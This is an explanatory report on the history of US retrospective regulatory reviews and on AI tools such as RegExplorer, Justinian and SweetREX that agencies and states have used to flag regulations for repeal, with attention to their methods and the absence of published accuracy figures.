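# What past retrospective regulatory reviews predict for AI-driven deregulation tools

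## Retrospective reviews of regulation since the 1970s

In a retrospective review, or regulatory lookback, an agency re-examines an existing rule to decide whether to keep, change or repeal it. US presidents have ordered federal agencies to carry out such reviews since 1978, and the European Union, Britain and Australia have their own versions. Since 2020 some US agencies and states have used artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work, mainly to read large bodies of regulation and flag rules that could be removed. Whether that helps depends a good deal on what limited the earlier reviews.

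### From statute to regulation

A federal regulation begins with a statute, a law that Congress passes. The statute often sets a goal and leaves the detail to an agency. The Clean Air Act, for instance, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national air quality standards, and the EPA works out the limit for each pollutant. The rules an agency issues under such a power are called regulations, and people and firms have to obey them as they obey the statute. Most federal law, by volume, is now made this way. Agencies issued 2,441 regulations in 2025, while Congress passed 68 laws (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*).

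Statutes differ in how much freedom they give agencies to change or drop rules. In *Learning from Experience* (2014), the Harvard economist Joseph Aldy notes that Congress sometimes prescribes the requirement itself and sometimes forbids the agency to consider costs. An agency cannot drop a rule that Congress requires, even if the rule does little or no good.

Agencies publish each final rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The rule's text then goes into the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), which arranges the rules in force by subject. The CFR has 50 titles, each covering a broad field such as energy or labor and divided into parts and sections. It had 140,000 pages in 1995, according to Government Executive's *20 Years of Regulatory Reform* (1998).

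Removing a section from the CFR normally requires another rulemaking, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies act, treats repealing a rule as a form of rulemaking. The agency must publish a proposal, take public comments (often for 60 days), answer them, and publish a final rule that removes the text. Opponents can then challenge the repeal in court. The Act allows an agency to skip the comment stage for "good cause", an exception that became important in 2025.

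The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), checks significant draft rules before agencies publish them. For the largest rules, broadly those with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year, agencies must estimate costs and benefits in advance. Agencies seldom compare these forecasts with what later happened. Pérez and Prasad (2020) point out in *The Role of Public Participation in Retrospective Review of Regulations* that Congress regularly examines spending programs before renewing their funding, whereas a rule stays in force whether or not anyone evaluates it.

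### The steps of a review

An agency that reviews its rules has to choose which ones to examine, judge them, decide what should happen to each, and change the text.

The size of the Code of Federal Regulations makes it hard to choose which rules to review. US agencies have relied on legal mandates to revisit particular rules, on their own staff's knowledge, and on outside suggestions. In 2009 the Department of Agriculture asked 6,000 employees in about 500 offices for ideas on its rural development work. When agencies asked the public for comments in 2011, Pérez and Prasad report, the Department of Agriculture received about 2,100 and the Treasury 14. Aldy warns about treating complaints as evidence, because firms complain about a rule that costs them money but may keep quiet about a useless one if they have already paid to comply and it now keeps competitors out.

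A reviewer may ask whether the statute requires a rule, whether the rule duplicates another, whether technology has made it obsolete, or whether its benefits have exceeded its costs. Measuring actual costs and benefits (ex post evaluation) is the most demanding test because it requires estimating what would have happened without the rule.

A review can also support tightening a rule. Congress capped sulfur dioxide from power plants in 1990 because of acid rain, and later research estimated that the health benefits of the cleaner air were about 100 times the cost of compliance. Aldy takes this as a case for a tighter cap, which a reviewer looking only for burdens would have missed. To change a rule's text in either direction, the agency must go through notice and comment again, or turn to Congress if the statute doesn't allow the change.

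### From Carter to Clinton

*Environmental Regulation Going Retro*, by the legal scholars Wiener and Ribeiro, recounts that Gerald Ford asked Congress in 1974 to re-examine the independent regulatory agencies, but that his own executive order, a written directive to federal agencies, covered only new proposals. In *Executive Order 12044* (1978), Jimmy Carter gave the first general instruction to review existing rules. He told agencies to check periodically whether each rule was achieving what Congress intended, efficiently and without unnecessary burdens.

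Carter let agencies choose which rules to review, using criteria that included the continued need for a rule, complaints about it, overlap with other rules and the time since its last evaluation. Agencies had to publish a first list for public comment, and each review had to follow the same steps as making a new rule. By the end of May 1978, Carter (1978) announced in *Improving Government Regulations* that every executive agency that issued regulations had published such a list. Agency heads also had to confirm, before approving a significant new rule, that there was a plan to evaluate it later. Pérez and Prasad (2020) found that no other president had made such a plan a condition of issuing a rule.

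Aldy sees a gap in Carter's scheme, which required reviewers to consider a rule's burdens but not its benefits. A rule with $100 million in costs and $10 billion in benefits could therefore look worse than one with $10 million in costs and $1 million in benefits.

Congress wrote much of Carter's list of criteria into the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980. Section 610 of the Act (reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Periodic review of rules*, 2017) covers rules with a "significant economic impact upon a substantial number of small entities", mostly small businesses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules*, agencies must review each of these rules within ten years of publication and announce every year which ones they will review next. The agencies themselves judge whether a rule's effect is large enough to qualify. According to Aldy, the EPA and the Occupational Safety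 and Health Administration reviewed only rules that they had expected to significantly affect small firms when they issued them. That left out rules with significant effects the agencies had not predicted, which a retrospective review ought to catch. Review rates stayed low, and few reviews led to a change.

Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 kept the duty to review existing rules, added a test that benefits to society should outweigh costs, and dropped Carter's requirement of an evaluation plan. It also shifted some control over reviews to the White House by letting OMB and a Task Force on Regulatory Relief, led by Vice President George H. W. Bush, pick rules for review and set the schedule. A 1981 progress report, now at the Reagan Library, cited as good news a one-third reduction in the size of the Federal Register and a drop of roughly half in the number of proposed rules,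 though neither figure shows whether any existing rule worked.

As president, Bush ordered a 90-day review in 1992 and froze most new rules to give agency staff time to review existing ones. Bush (1992), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, gave the purpose as "reducing the regulatory burden on the economy". Agencies again picked the rules, each under a senior official it designated in consultation with the White House's Council on Competitiveness. Some agencies said in a later survey that 90 days was too short to review significant rules thoroughly.

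Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's orders in September 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still governs White House review of new rules. The order required benefits to "justify" costs, a softer standard than Reagan's. It gave agencies 90 days to submit a program for reviewing their significant rules, and the vice president could add rules to the program. At the signing, Clinton reminded officials that he had also ordered agencies that month to eliminate half of their internal regulations, which bind the government's own staff (Clinton 1993, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

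In March 1995, during the first months of a Republican Congress, Clinton's *Memorandum on Regulatory Reform* (1995) told agencies to conduct a "page-by-page review" of every rule in force. Agencies were to ask five sensible questions about each rule: whether it was obsolete, whether a less intrusive method would reach the same goal, and whether markets, private standards or the states could do the job. Each agency had to set up a task force under a political appointee and, by June 1, deliver a list separating the rules it could change alone from those that needed a new statute. But Clinton also committed the government to cutting 16,000 pages of the CFR and modifying 31,000 more, together about a third of the total. A page target is easy to announce and check, but agencies can meet it without answering any of the five questions.

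The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure and recommends improvements, took a different approach in 1995. Its Recommendation 95-3 urged every agency to set up a standing process for deciding whether rules "should be retained, modified, or revoked", with priorities based on changed conditions, public views, and overlap between rules. ACUS set no target, and it urged agencies to provide adequate resources, which presidents had mostly left out of their orders.

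### From Bush to Biden

George W. Bush's OMB asked the public to suggest regulatory changes. It received 71 suggestions in 2001 and 316 in 2002, chose among them with the agencies, and began revising roughly 100 rules.

Barack Obama's first order on the subject, *Executive Order 13563* (2011), came closest to Carter's original question. It gave agencies 120 days to draft a plan for reviewing significant rules that might be "outmoded, ineffective, insufficient, or excessively burdensome". The word "insufficient" was unusual because it allowed a review to end with a stronger rule, and the order listed expansion among the possible outcomes. Sixteen months later, *Executive Order 13610* (2012) told agencies to invite suggestions regularly, report on progress, and give priority to reviews that promised measurable savings in money or paperwork, though agencies still chose which rules to review.

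In this wave, agencies planned more than 650 reviews and finished over a third within two years of settling their plans. More than 90 percent of the finished reviews led to changes in the CFR. The Department of Labor, for example, brought its chemical hazard labels into line with the international standard, which it expected to save manufacturers about $2.5 billion over five years. But Aldy, whom ACUS had commissioned to assess the program, found that in a sample of recent economically significant rules, at most about a tenth had come out of a review and none included a plan for evaluating the rule later.

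The White House's *Reducing Regulation and Controlling Regulatory Costs* (2017), Donald Trump's Executive Order 13771, required an agency that proposed a new regulation to identify at least two for repeal. It also capped the net cost of the year's new and repealed rules at zero, without counting their benefits. Repeals still had to comply with the Administrative Procedure Act. A month later, the White House's *Enforcing the Regulatory Reform Agenda* (2017), Executive Order 13777, required each agency to appoint a Regulatory Reform Officer and a task force of senior officials to find candidates for repeal, replacement or modification. The task forces looked for six kinds of rule, including ones that inhibited job creation, were "outdated, unnecessary, or ineffective", or imposed costs above their benefits. Agencies had to measure their progress in finding such rules.

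Pérez and Prasad cite scholars who made a reasonable case for the quota. They thought it might finally force agencies to review their old rules, since an agency would have to do so before issuing a new one. But I think agencies could meet the quota with the least effort by removing whichever rules were easiest to remove. Joe Biden revoked both orders in January 2021.

Every president from Carter to Trump ordered agencies to review their existing rules. Evaluators have repeatedly found limited results. Aldy describes a "mixed track record", and Wiener and Ribeiro describe "partial and slow progress".

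One reason is that agency staff do reviews on top of their other work, and almost all the agencies in one 1990s survey said they lacked time and money. Another is that managers tend to reward regulators for new rules, and revising an old one can look like an admission of error. Wiener and Ribeiro put more weight on the purpose of the reviews. Reviewers mostly looked for costs to cut in single rules, and rarely compared forecasts with outcomes across many rules, which is how an agency would learn to forecast better. Aldy suspects that presidents keep ordering reviews partly to show opponents of regulation that they are making an effort. It is also hard to tell how much any of the orders achieved, because nobody knows which rules the agencies would have changed anyway.

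### The 2025 orders

After Trump returned to office, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Executive Order 14192, 2025) raised the ratio to ten, requiring an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten for repeal. It also required the total cost of new rules, net of repeals, to be "significantly less than zero" for the fiscal year. Agencies choose which rules to repeal, while the director of OMB sets their cost allowances and decides how rules and costs are counted. The order also widened the definition of a regulation to include guidance documents, memoranda and policy statements. Many of these never went through notice and comment, so an agency can withdraw them far more easily than a rule in the CFR.

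The other change was a new participant, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created on January 20, 2025. It began as a unit in the Executive Office of the President led by Elon Musk, and is not a cabinet department despite its name. Its mission was to modernize federal technology and software, and it placed a team in each agency. In February, *Ensuring Lawful Governance and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Deregulatory* (2025), Executive Order 14219, required agency heads, with their DOGE team leads and OMB, to start reviewing all their regulations, apart from exempt fields such as defense and immigration. Within 60 days they had to send OIRA a list of the regulations that fell into seven classes. Carter had given agencies the same 60 days just to draft their criteria and a first list of candidates.

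Four of the seven classes concern legal authority: rules that raise constitutional problems, rest on unlawful delegations of power, depart from the "best reading" of the statute, or settle major questions without clear authority from Congress. The Supreme Court had made it easier to challenge rules on such grounds in 2024, when it told courts in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. The other three classes concern costs that outweigh benefits, harm to the national interest, and undue burdens on small business. Trump did not ask agencies to find out whether a rule was achieving the purpose Congress had set, which had been Carter's starting point. He also told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules that failed the "best reading" test, so a rule could lose much of its force before its text changed.

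Dobkin and colleagues report that in October 2025, OIRA encouraged agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" rules under the good-cause exception, without public comment, and promised to review such repeals within 14 days instead of up to 120. In a slide deck leaked in July 2025, DOGE had already proposed that agencies use AI to analyze more than 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate the half that were "not statutorily required" by January 2026.

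## The AI review tools and how they work

DOGE's plan was the most ambitious of several attempts since 2019 to use software to review a body of regulation and identify provisions that could be removed. The tools work in roughly the same way. A user loads the text of the rules, often with the statutes behind them, and the software flags sections that meet some test. Agency staff then receive the flagged sections in a spreadsheet or report and decide what to do. The tools differ most in the test they apply and in how much of the later paperwork they draft.

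Tools from around 2020 use natural language processing, which analyzes text largely by its wording. They can find two sections with nearly the same content, or a broken citation, but they can't give a legal opinion. The tools of 2025 use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A language model can read a rule alongside a statute and write a paragraph on whether the statute requires the rule, but the paragraph will read well even if it is wrong.

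### RegExplorer at the health department and in Ohio

Before language models were good enough to help, the consulting firm Deloitte used text analysis software to search all 217,714 sections of the 2017 Code of Federal Regulations for candidates for reform. Provalis Research's *Text Analytics in Practice*, a blog post by a company that sells such software, mentions one example: a rule on log drives along a northern river where there had been no log drive since 1937. The wording of a rule like that can look current, so someone still has to know that the log drives have stopped.

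Deloitte's tool for regulatory review, RegExplorer, dates from 2020. *Regulatory Intelligence and Simplification*, a 2021 Deloitte product page, describes two stages. The first is research into the regulatory background of a topic or institution. In the second, the software compares the client's regulations with one another and with those of other governments, and marks sections that may be out of date, redundant or in conflict, or that have "broken" citations. It also maps the links between rules, so officials can see which other rules a change would affect.

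Software of this type usually turns each section into a list of numbers that reflects its wording. Sections with similar wording get similar numbers, so a group of closely matching sections from different agencies suggests duplication. Checking citations is simpler, since the software follows each reference to see whether its target still exists. Both methods produce leads for a specialist to check.

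The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was an early customer. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, studied its project for ACUS in *Artificial Intelligence for Retrospective Regulatory Review* (2023). She reports that HHS began with a 2019 pilot named "AI for Deregulation" and in November 2020 launched a "Regulatory Clean Up Initiative" that ran the tool over the department's regulations. Despite the pilot's name, the result was a final rule that corrected nearly 100 citations and a batch of typing errors.

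HHS called the scan a first-of-its-kind automated process, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Tool Will Examine Health Rules for Errors, Inconsistencies* (2020) reported on the day of the announcement. Sharkey points out that the public first heard of the tool when the finished rule appeared. HHS used this kind of analysis to justify more reviews as well as to find things to fix. When it issued a rule that would require it to review nearly all its regulations every ten years, it cited an "artificial-intelligence-driven data analysis" of its older rules as a reason, according to Healthcare IT News' *HHS releases final rule requiring once-a-decade regulatory reviews*.

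Ohio used RegExplorer on its state administrative code, with a reported budget of up to $1.2 million, and has measured the results mainly by the number of words removed.

Deloitte's *RegExplorer*, a listing on the British government's marketplace for public buyers, now advertises "agentic AI" alongside the older methods. Deloitte offers to make rules machine-readable by breaking them into acts, facts and duties. A licence costs £8,000 a year. Customers cannot upload their own documents to the web application and must have Deloitte do it, and the firm concedes that the available data sets limit the service. It also promises "no AI hallucinations", meaning no invented statements, and credits this to "expert validation". The promise therefore depends on the people who check the output, and Deloitte gives no figure for how often they find mistakes.

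### Other federal experiments

Sharkey found three more federal projects, and they show that a review tool doesn't have to hunt for deletions.

The Department of Transportation reviews all its regulations on a ten-year cycle. Its technology office built a "RegData Dashboard" on QuantGov, open-source software that estimates the regulatory burden of a text. QuantGov comes from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. The department drafts its rules in a fixed format that records, for instance, who must comply and who enforces them, so its specialists can encode a rule for a computer with fairly little effort and without software that infers the meaning of free text.

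The Department of Defense built GAMECHANGER for its own policies, which came from many offices and were hard to search. The tool gathers them in one place and helps staff avoid writing new policies that repeat or contradict old ones. One official told Sharkey that answering a policy question had gone "from months to seconds" and that the tool saved almost $11 million a year. The savings figure is the department's own estimate and comes from that single interview.

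The smallest project was the only one with a built-in check. The General Services Administration, which supplies shared services to other agencies, worked with the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services for three months on rules about subsidies for portable oxygen systems. They used software from two Dutch organizations because the Dutch government already had similar technology in its health care and immigration services. Staff at the Medicare agency had already found contradictions in these rules, and the software found them too. This was a decent but limited test, which shows that the software could catch known errors in one small set of rules but not how many false alarms it would raise in a large one.

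### Virginia's agents

Virginia began using AI late in a deregulation campaign that it had run mostly by hand. In 2022 Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, told state agencies to cut their regulatory requirements by 25 percent and created an Office of Regulatory Management to oversee them. In July 2025 he announced that they had reached the target. He now wanted a 35 percent cut, and he issued Executive Order 51, which brought in AI to help find further reductions.

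VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm* reported that the state hired Vulcan Technologies, a young company, on a three-month contract for $150,000. Vulcan's product, Justinian, first collects the state's regulations together with state and federal law. It then splits them into separate provisions, because a long section may contain one clause that a statute requires and another that an agency added. Then "thousands of [AI] agents running concurrently", in the words of Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, work out what could change and draft new wording.

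An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps. It might look up a statute, compare a rule with it, and check a second source before reporting. Jones says Vulcan's agents were trained on American case law. Their reports go to the state agencies, which choose the cuts. Reeve Bull, who ran the Office of Regulatory Management, called the agents "another set of eyes". The contract also called for recommended wording for new regulations, an economic impact analysis and a plan for a statewide rollout, but VPM News could not confirm with the state before publication that the work had produced these.

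The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report*, released in January 2026 at the end of Youngkin's term, lists tasks for the AI tools beyond cutting: finding contradictions between regulations and statutes, assessing costs and benefits, and comparing Virginia's rules with those of other states. Vulcan's software also scanned every guidance document on the state's regulatory website and suggested text 10 to 50 percent shorter for most of them. These documents explain rules and are not supposed to add requirements.

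Few of those edits can have made it into the state's totals. Virginia cut its guidance by about half, but the office writes that this came "almost exclusively" from dropping whole documents, and that many agencies ran out of time to shorten the rest. An AI vendor developed a separate tool for documents incorporated by reference, which are outside texts, such as technical standards, that a regulation makes binding by citing them. The tool pulls the requirements out of each document and marks the parts that the state should keep as regulation, but the project started too late to process them all.

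Each section of Virginia's code cites at least one statute as its authority, but the office acknowledges that these citations are often incomplete. They tend to omit provisions in the state budget and almost never mention federal law. When a citation is incomplete, the software has to search all of Virginia and federal law for the missing basis, which takes a long time and is "prone to producing false positives", meaning that the tool flags rules that the law does require. The office wants agencies to fill in the citations, which it thinks would take them little time. It does not estimate how many false positives there were.

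The office's verdict on the pilot also deserves some caution because its account of the timing is inconsistent. It writes that Youngkin issued the July order after the pilot had "proved highly successful", but elsewhere in the same report it writes that the order launched the pilot. Vulcan's contract was due to run until the end of August, so the governor was praising a project that had not finished.

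Vulcan and the state also wanted to do more than tidy the code. Jones told VPM News that AI could "supplant the unelected administrative state" and directly carry out elected officials' wishes. Bull expected the technology to allow smaller teams of state employees, though he said people would still have to make sure the results matched officials' goals.

### SweetREX at the housing department

SweetREX goes furthest into the rulemaking process. DOGE staff built it at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and named it after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate. Much of what is publicly known about the tool comes from slides and a reviewer guide that Democracy Forward, a legal group that often opposes the Trump administration in court, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* describes how DOGE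 presented the tool to the department in the summer of 2025. DOGE itself used the phrase "regulation extermination".

DOGE's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, the set of documents that came out of that request, describes the tool in some detail. The software runs mainly on Gemini, Google's family of language models. It works through a department's regulations one section at a time, taking as input the section's text and the statutes behind it. Each part of the CFR has a note listing the laws the agency relies on. DOGE's example is HUD's ethics rules, which bar its employees from certain housing investments. For every section in a part, the software fetches the statutes in that note from the official US Code website and attaches them, along with any others the section cites.

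This is a sensible way to keep a language model close to the text of the law, but the model won't have any statute that the agency's note omits. Virginia ran into this problem.

The model also receives instructions, or prompts, that DOGE says total more than 8,000 words. Under these instructions, the model is supposed to judge each section against nine criteria, most of them from Trump's February 2025 order. The criteria are available to the public without the full prompts. HUD released the title of one slide, "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", but withheld its content, citing the exemption for internal government deliberations. The slide presumably showed how strictly the model should judge.

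The tool produces a spreadsheet with one row per section. Each row has a yes or no on whether a statute requires the section, an explanation, and a recommendation to keep, delete or partly delete it. According to DOGE's list of features, the tool also summarizes the section, points to the most relevant passages of the statute, shows how the section would read after the cut, and counts the words removed. One example in the reviewers' guide is a set of Department of Agriculture rules on sugar, which suggests that DOGE also had other departments in mind.

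The spreadsheet goes to a program group, the staff who run the housing program in question. They accept or change each recommendation, with deletion as the default, to produce a "delete plan". The software then produces a marked-up copy of the regulation and drafts both a notice of proposed rulemaking and a direct final rule. The first is the ordinary route, with public comment, and the second is a shorter route for uncontroversial changes, which take effect unless someone objects. DOGE supplied both drafts because the extra effort was "minimal", and it let the department choose between them. HUD's lawyers then edit or rewrite the drafts and send them to OIRA.

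After the public has commented, the tool groups comments that make the same argument and drafts responses. Officials select the arguments they think belong in the final rule, and the tool drafts the rule. DOGE told HUD that the draft would arrive by email within a few minutes. Finally, the tool goes through the department's earlier notifications and drafts updates to them. Some of this was still planned when DOGE made its pitch, since the slides schedule comment analysis for early August and final rules for September.

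DOGE promoted SweetREX to HUD by saying it would let each agency "easily meet the 10:1 cut ratio" in Trump's order and save over 90 percent of the time that rulemaking takes. DOGE also made a table comparing "DOGE ai" with an unnamed rival, "Other ai", on 13 features, which don't include accuracy. The table gives DOGE's tool a yes on all 13 and the rival a no on all 13.

### Decisions on 1,083 sections

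The slide deck, which was dated July 1, 2025, and leaked that month, covered the whole government. According to beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, which excerpts the original Washington Post report, DOGE predicted that removing about 100,000 of some 200,000 federal regulations would save trillions of dollars, partly from "external investment" that it did not specify.

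DOGE probably uses "regulations" to mean sections of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Deloitte counted almost 218,000 sections in the 2017 CFR, close to DOGE's total, and SweetREX treats each section as a unit. A single rule can fill dozens of sections, so 100,000 sections would be fewer than 100,000 separate rules, though still about half of the Code.

According to the same deck, the tool had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks and written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that staff had recently used an AI tool on hundreds of lines of regulation, perhaps more than 1,000.

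Each of the 1,083 decisions is an entry in a spreadsheet. A decision can be to keep a section, and a decision to delete one does not change the law until the department completes a rulemaking. DOGE did not say how many of the decisions were deletions. Some news outlets took the decisions to mean that the rules were gone. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* reported that DOGE had "deleted more than a thousand federal regulations".

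A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register show whether HUD has repealed or written any rule based on SweetREX's recommendations. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, including whether it had deployed SweetREX, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool. At the time of the leak, White House spokesman Harrison Fields said that "no single plan has been approved or green-lit", according to The Western Journal.

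### Other governments

Two other American projects began at about the same time. South Carolina worked with Google on an AI review of its state regulations. The San Francisco city attorney's office worked with a Stanford University research lab on a narrower tool, which searches the city code for passages requiring city staff to write reports, so that the city could drop unneeded reports. Checking whether a passage requires a report is much easier than checking whether a rule has a legal basis, because a reader can see the requirement at once. Jones, of Vulcan, cites San Francisco, a strongly Democratic city, as proof that the idea appeals to both parties.

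The Virginia office wrote in January 2026 that other states were "now following suit" with AI pilots like its own, but it did not name them. It does name Texas, Indiana, Alaska and South Carolina as states that have adopted some version of its wider program of targets, cost-benefit analysis and a central office. A state can run that program without any AI. The Dutch work in health care and immigration predates all the language-model tools. In Britain, Deloitte lists RegExplorer as available to public bodies, but the listing doesn't show whether any of them has bought it.

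### The tools compared

The table sets the main tools beside the two federal experiments that dealt with regulations on the public.

| Tool and user | Question about each rule | Kind of model | Role of staff | Published accuracy figures | Source of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegExplorer (HHS, Ohio) | Is the text outdated, duplicated, in conflict or wrongly cited? | Text analysis and machine learning; now also agentic AI | Specialists judge the flagged sections | None from Deloitte | Deloitte, the seller; HHS, a customer |
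| Justinian (Virginia) | Does the provision go beyond the statute, contradict another rule or use too many words? | Many language-model agents | Agencies receive reports and choose the cuts | None; the state mentions false positives without a rate | Vulcan, the seller; Virginia Office of Regulatory Management, the sponsor |
| SweetREX (HUD) | Does a statute require this section? | Language model, mainly Gemini, with long prompts | Program staff accept or override; lawyers edit the drafts | None from DOGE | DOGE, the builder |
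| RegData Dashboard (Transportation) | How much regulation does the text contain? | Text analysis on rules in a fixed format | Officials use the results to plan reviews and policy | None | Department documents, through Sharkey |
| Dutch software (Medicare agency) | Do these rules contradict each other? | Cross-domain rule analysis | Staff had identified contradictions in advance | Found the expected contradictions; no error rate | Sharkey, an outside researcher |

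The accuracy column is the weakest. In principle, accuracy would not be difficult to measure. An agency could run the tool on a few hundred sections that its lawyers have already judged, then count how often it would have deleted something the law requires and how often it missed something useless. Deloitte, Virginia and DOGE have each had the material for such a test, but none of them reports a result with its claims. Cary Coglianese, who directs the Penn Program on Regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told VPM News that governments should test several models or variants against one another and keep checking their performance, with more scrutiny as the stakes rise.

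Outsiders often don't know that an agency is using a tool, so they can't easily fill the gap. In 2023 the federal advisers at ACUS recommended, in *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules*, that agencies disclose whether and how they use such software and train their staff in its risks. HHS had announced its tool only along with the results, and SweetREX became public through a leak and a records request. Sharkey and her co-author Cade Mallett go further than ACUS on one point, insisting that review tools should be open source so that agencies can share them and avoid depending on one supplier. GAMECHANGER meets that standard, since nearly all its code is public, but RegExplorer and Justinian are commercial products.

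### The case for the tools

The best argument for these tools is how badly manual review has gone, and it had not improved much when Sharkey interviewed officials at eight more agencies. The Department of Education still did its reviews entirely by hand, which one official called "pretty labor intensive". One outsider she interviewed thought AI suited the job "because no one wants to do the work, and it's low priority". Virginia law already required agencies to review every regulation every four years, but by the state's own account, they often skipped the reviews or declared every rule necessary without analysis.

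Software can at least read the whole Code. Earlier reviewers relied on complaints and staff memory, which left most of it unexamined. A tool that goes through every section will reach rules that nobody has complained about, including some that everyone has forgotten. Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the US Digital Service, told VPM News that governments have built up regulations "by adding and adding and never subtracting". People writing new rules rarely have time to look for all the old ones that overlap with them. Deloitte adds that staff take their knowledge of the rules with them when they retire.

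Speed and low cost are the other attractions. Virginia's office writes that its tools gave agencies "nearly instantaneous insights" into questions that would have taken people countless hours. The office had a staff of four. Its contract with Vulcan cost an eighth of Ohio's reported ceiling for RegExplorer, although the two projects differed in length and scope. Even if most of a tool's suggestions were useless, the few good ones could be worth much more than the $150,000 a state might spend to find them, provided that someone sorts the good from the bad.

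Supporters and skeptics disagree about that last condition. Nearly all the officials Sharkey interviewed were open to AI, and they suggested modest uses, such as finding dead citations or listing rules that nobody had edited for decades. A clerk can confirm a dead citation in a minute. Two of the outsiders she spoke to, who called themselves "AI skeptics", argued that much regulatory text depends too heavily on its context for software to replace an agency's experience. Their argument is strongest when a tool gives a legal opinion, as SweetREX does, because a lawyer has to reread the rule and the statutes to check that opinion properly. If the lawyer does so, the software saves much less time than it seems to.

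## Finding outdated rules and broken text

Reviewers first choose which rules to examine, and software should help most at this step because it can read them all. The best-documented case is the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which scanned its regulations in 2019, corrected some of the faults, and then used the results to argue for a far larger change.

### How agencies chose rules by hand

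In 1978 some members of the public asked the Carter administration to make agencies review every rule three to five years after issuing it. According to HHS's January 2021 rule, *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely*, the administration declined because agencies lacked the resources. It told agencies to concentrate on rules that no longer served their purpose or had caused trouble. That was reasonable, but an agency often can't tell whether a rule still serves its purpose until it reviews the rule.

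Suggestions from the public help agencies find outdated rules, because the people affected by a rule know it well, but relying on these suggestions favors organized groups. HHS borrowed the political scientist Mancur Olson's argument that an industry that benefits from a rule will organize to defend it, while consumers and small firms each lose too little to bother complaining. Agencies can also be slow to act on the suggestions they receive. In September 2017 two centers of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, asked which of their rules they should change or repeal. Three years later, commenters complained that they had sent detailed suggestions and seen no result. By late 2021, according to HHS's *Withdrawing Rule on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2022), the FDA was planning several changes to veterinary rules based partly on the replies.

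Agencies tend to put off reviews when the choice is left to them. A 2019 study for HHS concluded that its divisions had relegated this kind of housekeeping to "rainy day activities". In a Brookings analysis that HHS cites, Connor Raso found that by the end of August 2013 the department had finished 33 of the 83 reviews it planned in 2012. It issued 247 rules between January 2011 and that date. The legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, whom HHS also quotes, points out that hardly anyone blames an agency for a weak review, because few people watch a rule once it is in force.

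Under a fixed schedule, agencies don't choose which rules to review. Texas requires agencies to review each rule every four years, and New York every five. In New Jersey, a rule lapses after seven years unless the agency extends it. Every rule then comes up for review, but the review may not be careful, as Virginia's neglected four-year reviews show.

### What Section 610 reviews produced

Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act sets a ten-year schedule for reviewing rules that heavily burden small organizations, and in 1996 Congress strengthened those organizations' right to sue agencies that don't comply. Even so, HHS counted only three final rules since 2011 that came from such reviews. They revised the conditions that nursing homes (2016), home health agencies (2017), and hospitals and some other providers (2019) must meet to participate in Medicare and Medicaid.

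To judge whether three was a low number, HHS estimated how many reviews were due. It has roughly 18,000 regulations, counting each section of the CFR as one. It assumed that an average rulemaking produces five sections, which gives 3,600 rulemakings, and that about 11 percent of these, or 396, affected enough small organizations to fall under Section 610. If each comes up once a decade, HHS should review about 40 a year. The three rules amended about 130 sections, equivalent to 26 average rulemakings, so ten years of these reviews changed fewer rules than the 40 HHS should have reviewed in a single year.

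Critics quote a smaller figure. *Evidence-Free Policymaking at the Department of Health and Human Services* (Broughel, 2021) puts the three actions at about 0.7 percent of the department's rulemakings. Broughel is an economist at the Mercatus Center, and HHS had drawn on his work for its own analysis of costs. He divided 26 by all 3,600 rulemakings, most of which Section 610 does not cover. Dividing by the 396 it covers gives about 6.6 percent.

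Even 6.6 percent is probably too low for the share of rules HHS reviewed. The department had counted only reviews that ended in a new or amended rule, but Section 610 expressly allows a review to end with a decision to leave the rule alone. HHS rejected its earlier count for this reason in 2022. But it had also found rules in its published agendas that were labeled as Section 610 reviews and hadn't resulted from one. The agendas are a poor guide to how many rules HHS examined, which is itself a problem after forty years of the requirement.

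### The 2019 scan

The scan used Deloitte's text analysis software, and commenters later complained that they could not see its method. The results HHS reported mix definite faults with much vaguer leads.

| What the scan counted | Result | What staff still had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations from before 1990 that nobody had edited | 85% | Whether the rules still work |
| References to CFR sections that no longer exist | Nearly 300 | Where the text went, if anywhere |
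| Requirements to submit paper documents in three or four copies | More than 50 | Whether anyone still needs the copies |
| Sections that might benefit from streamlining because they resemble others | 159 | Whether the overlap has a purpose |
| CFR parts that name no responsible body | 114, of which 17 may be in the wrong place | Who runs them |
| Sections that merited consideration for reform | Over 1,200 | Whether a change is worth the effort |

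The clean-up rule that followed in November 2020 amended 46 parts of the CFR. HHS (2020) said its specialists had validated the software's findings before the department acted on them. HHS skipped public comment under the good-cause exception, arguing that the changes affected nobody's duties. It added that under manual review, an agency rarely finds it worthwhile to run a separate rulemaking to fix one wrong number, so small errors accumulate until someone corrects them together.

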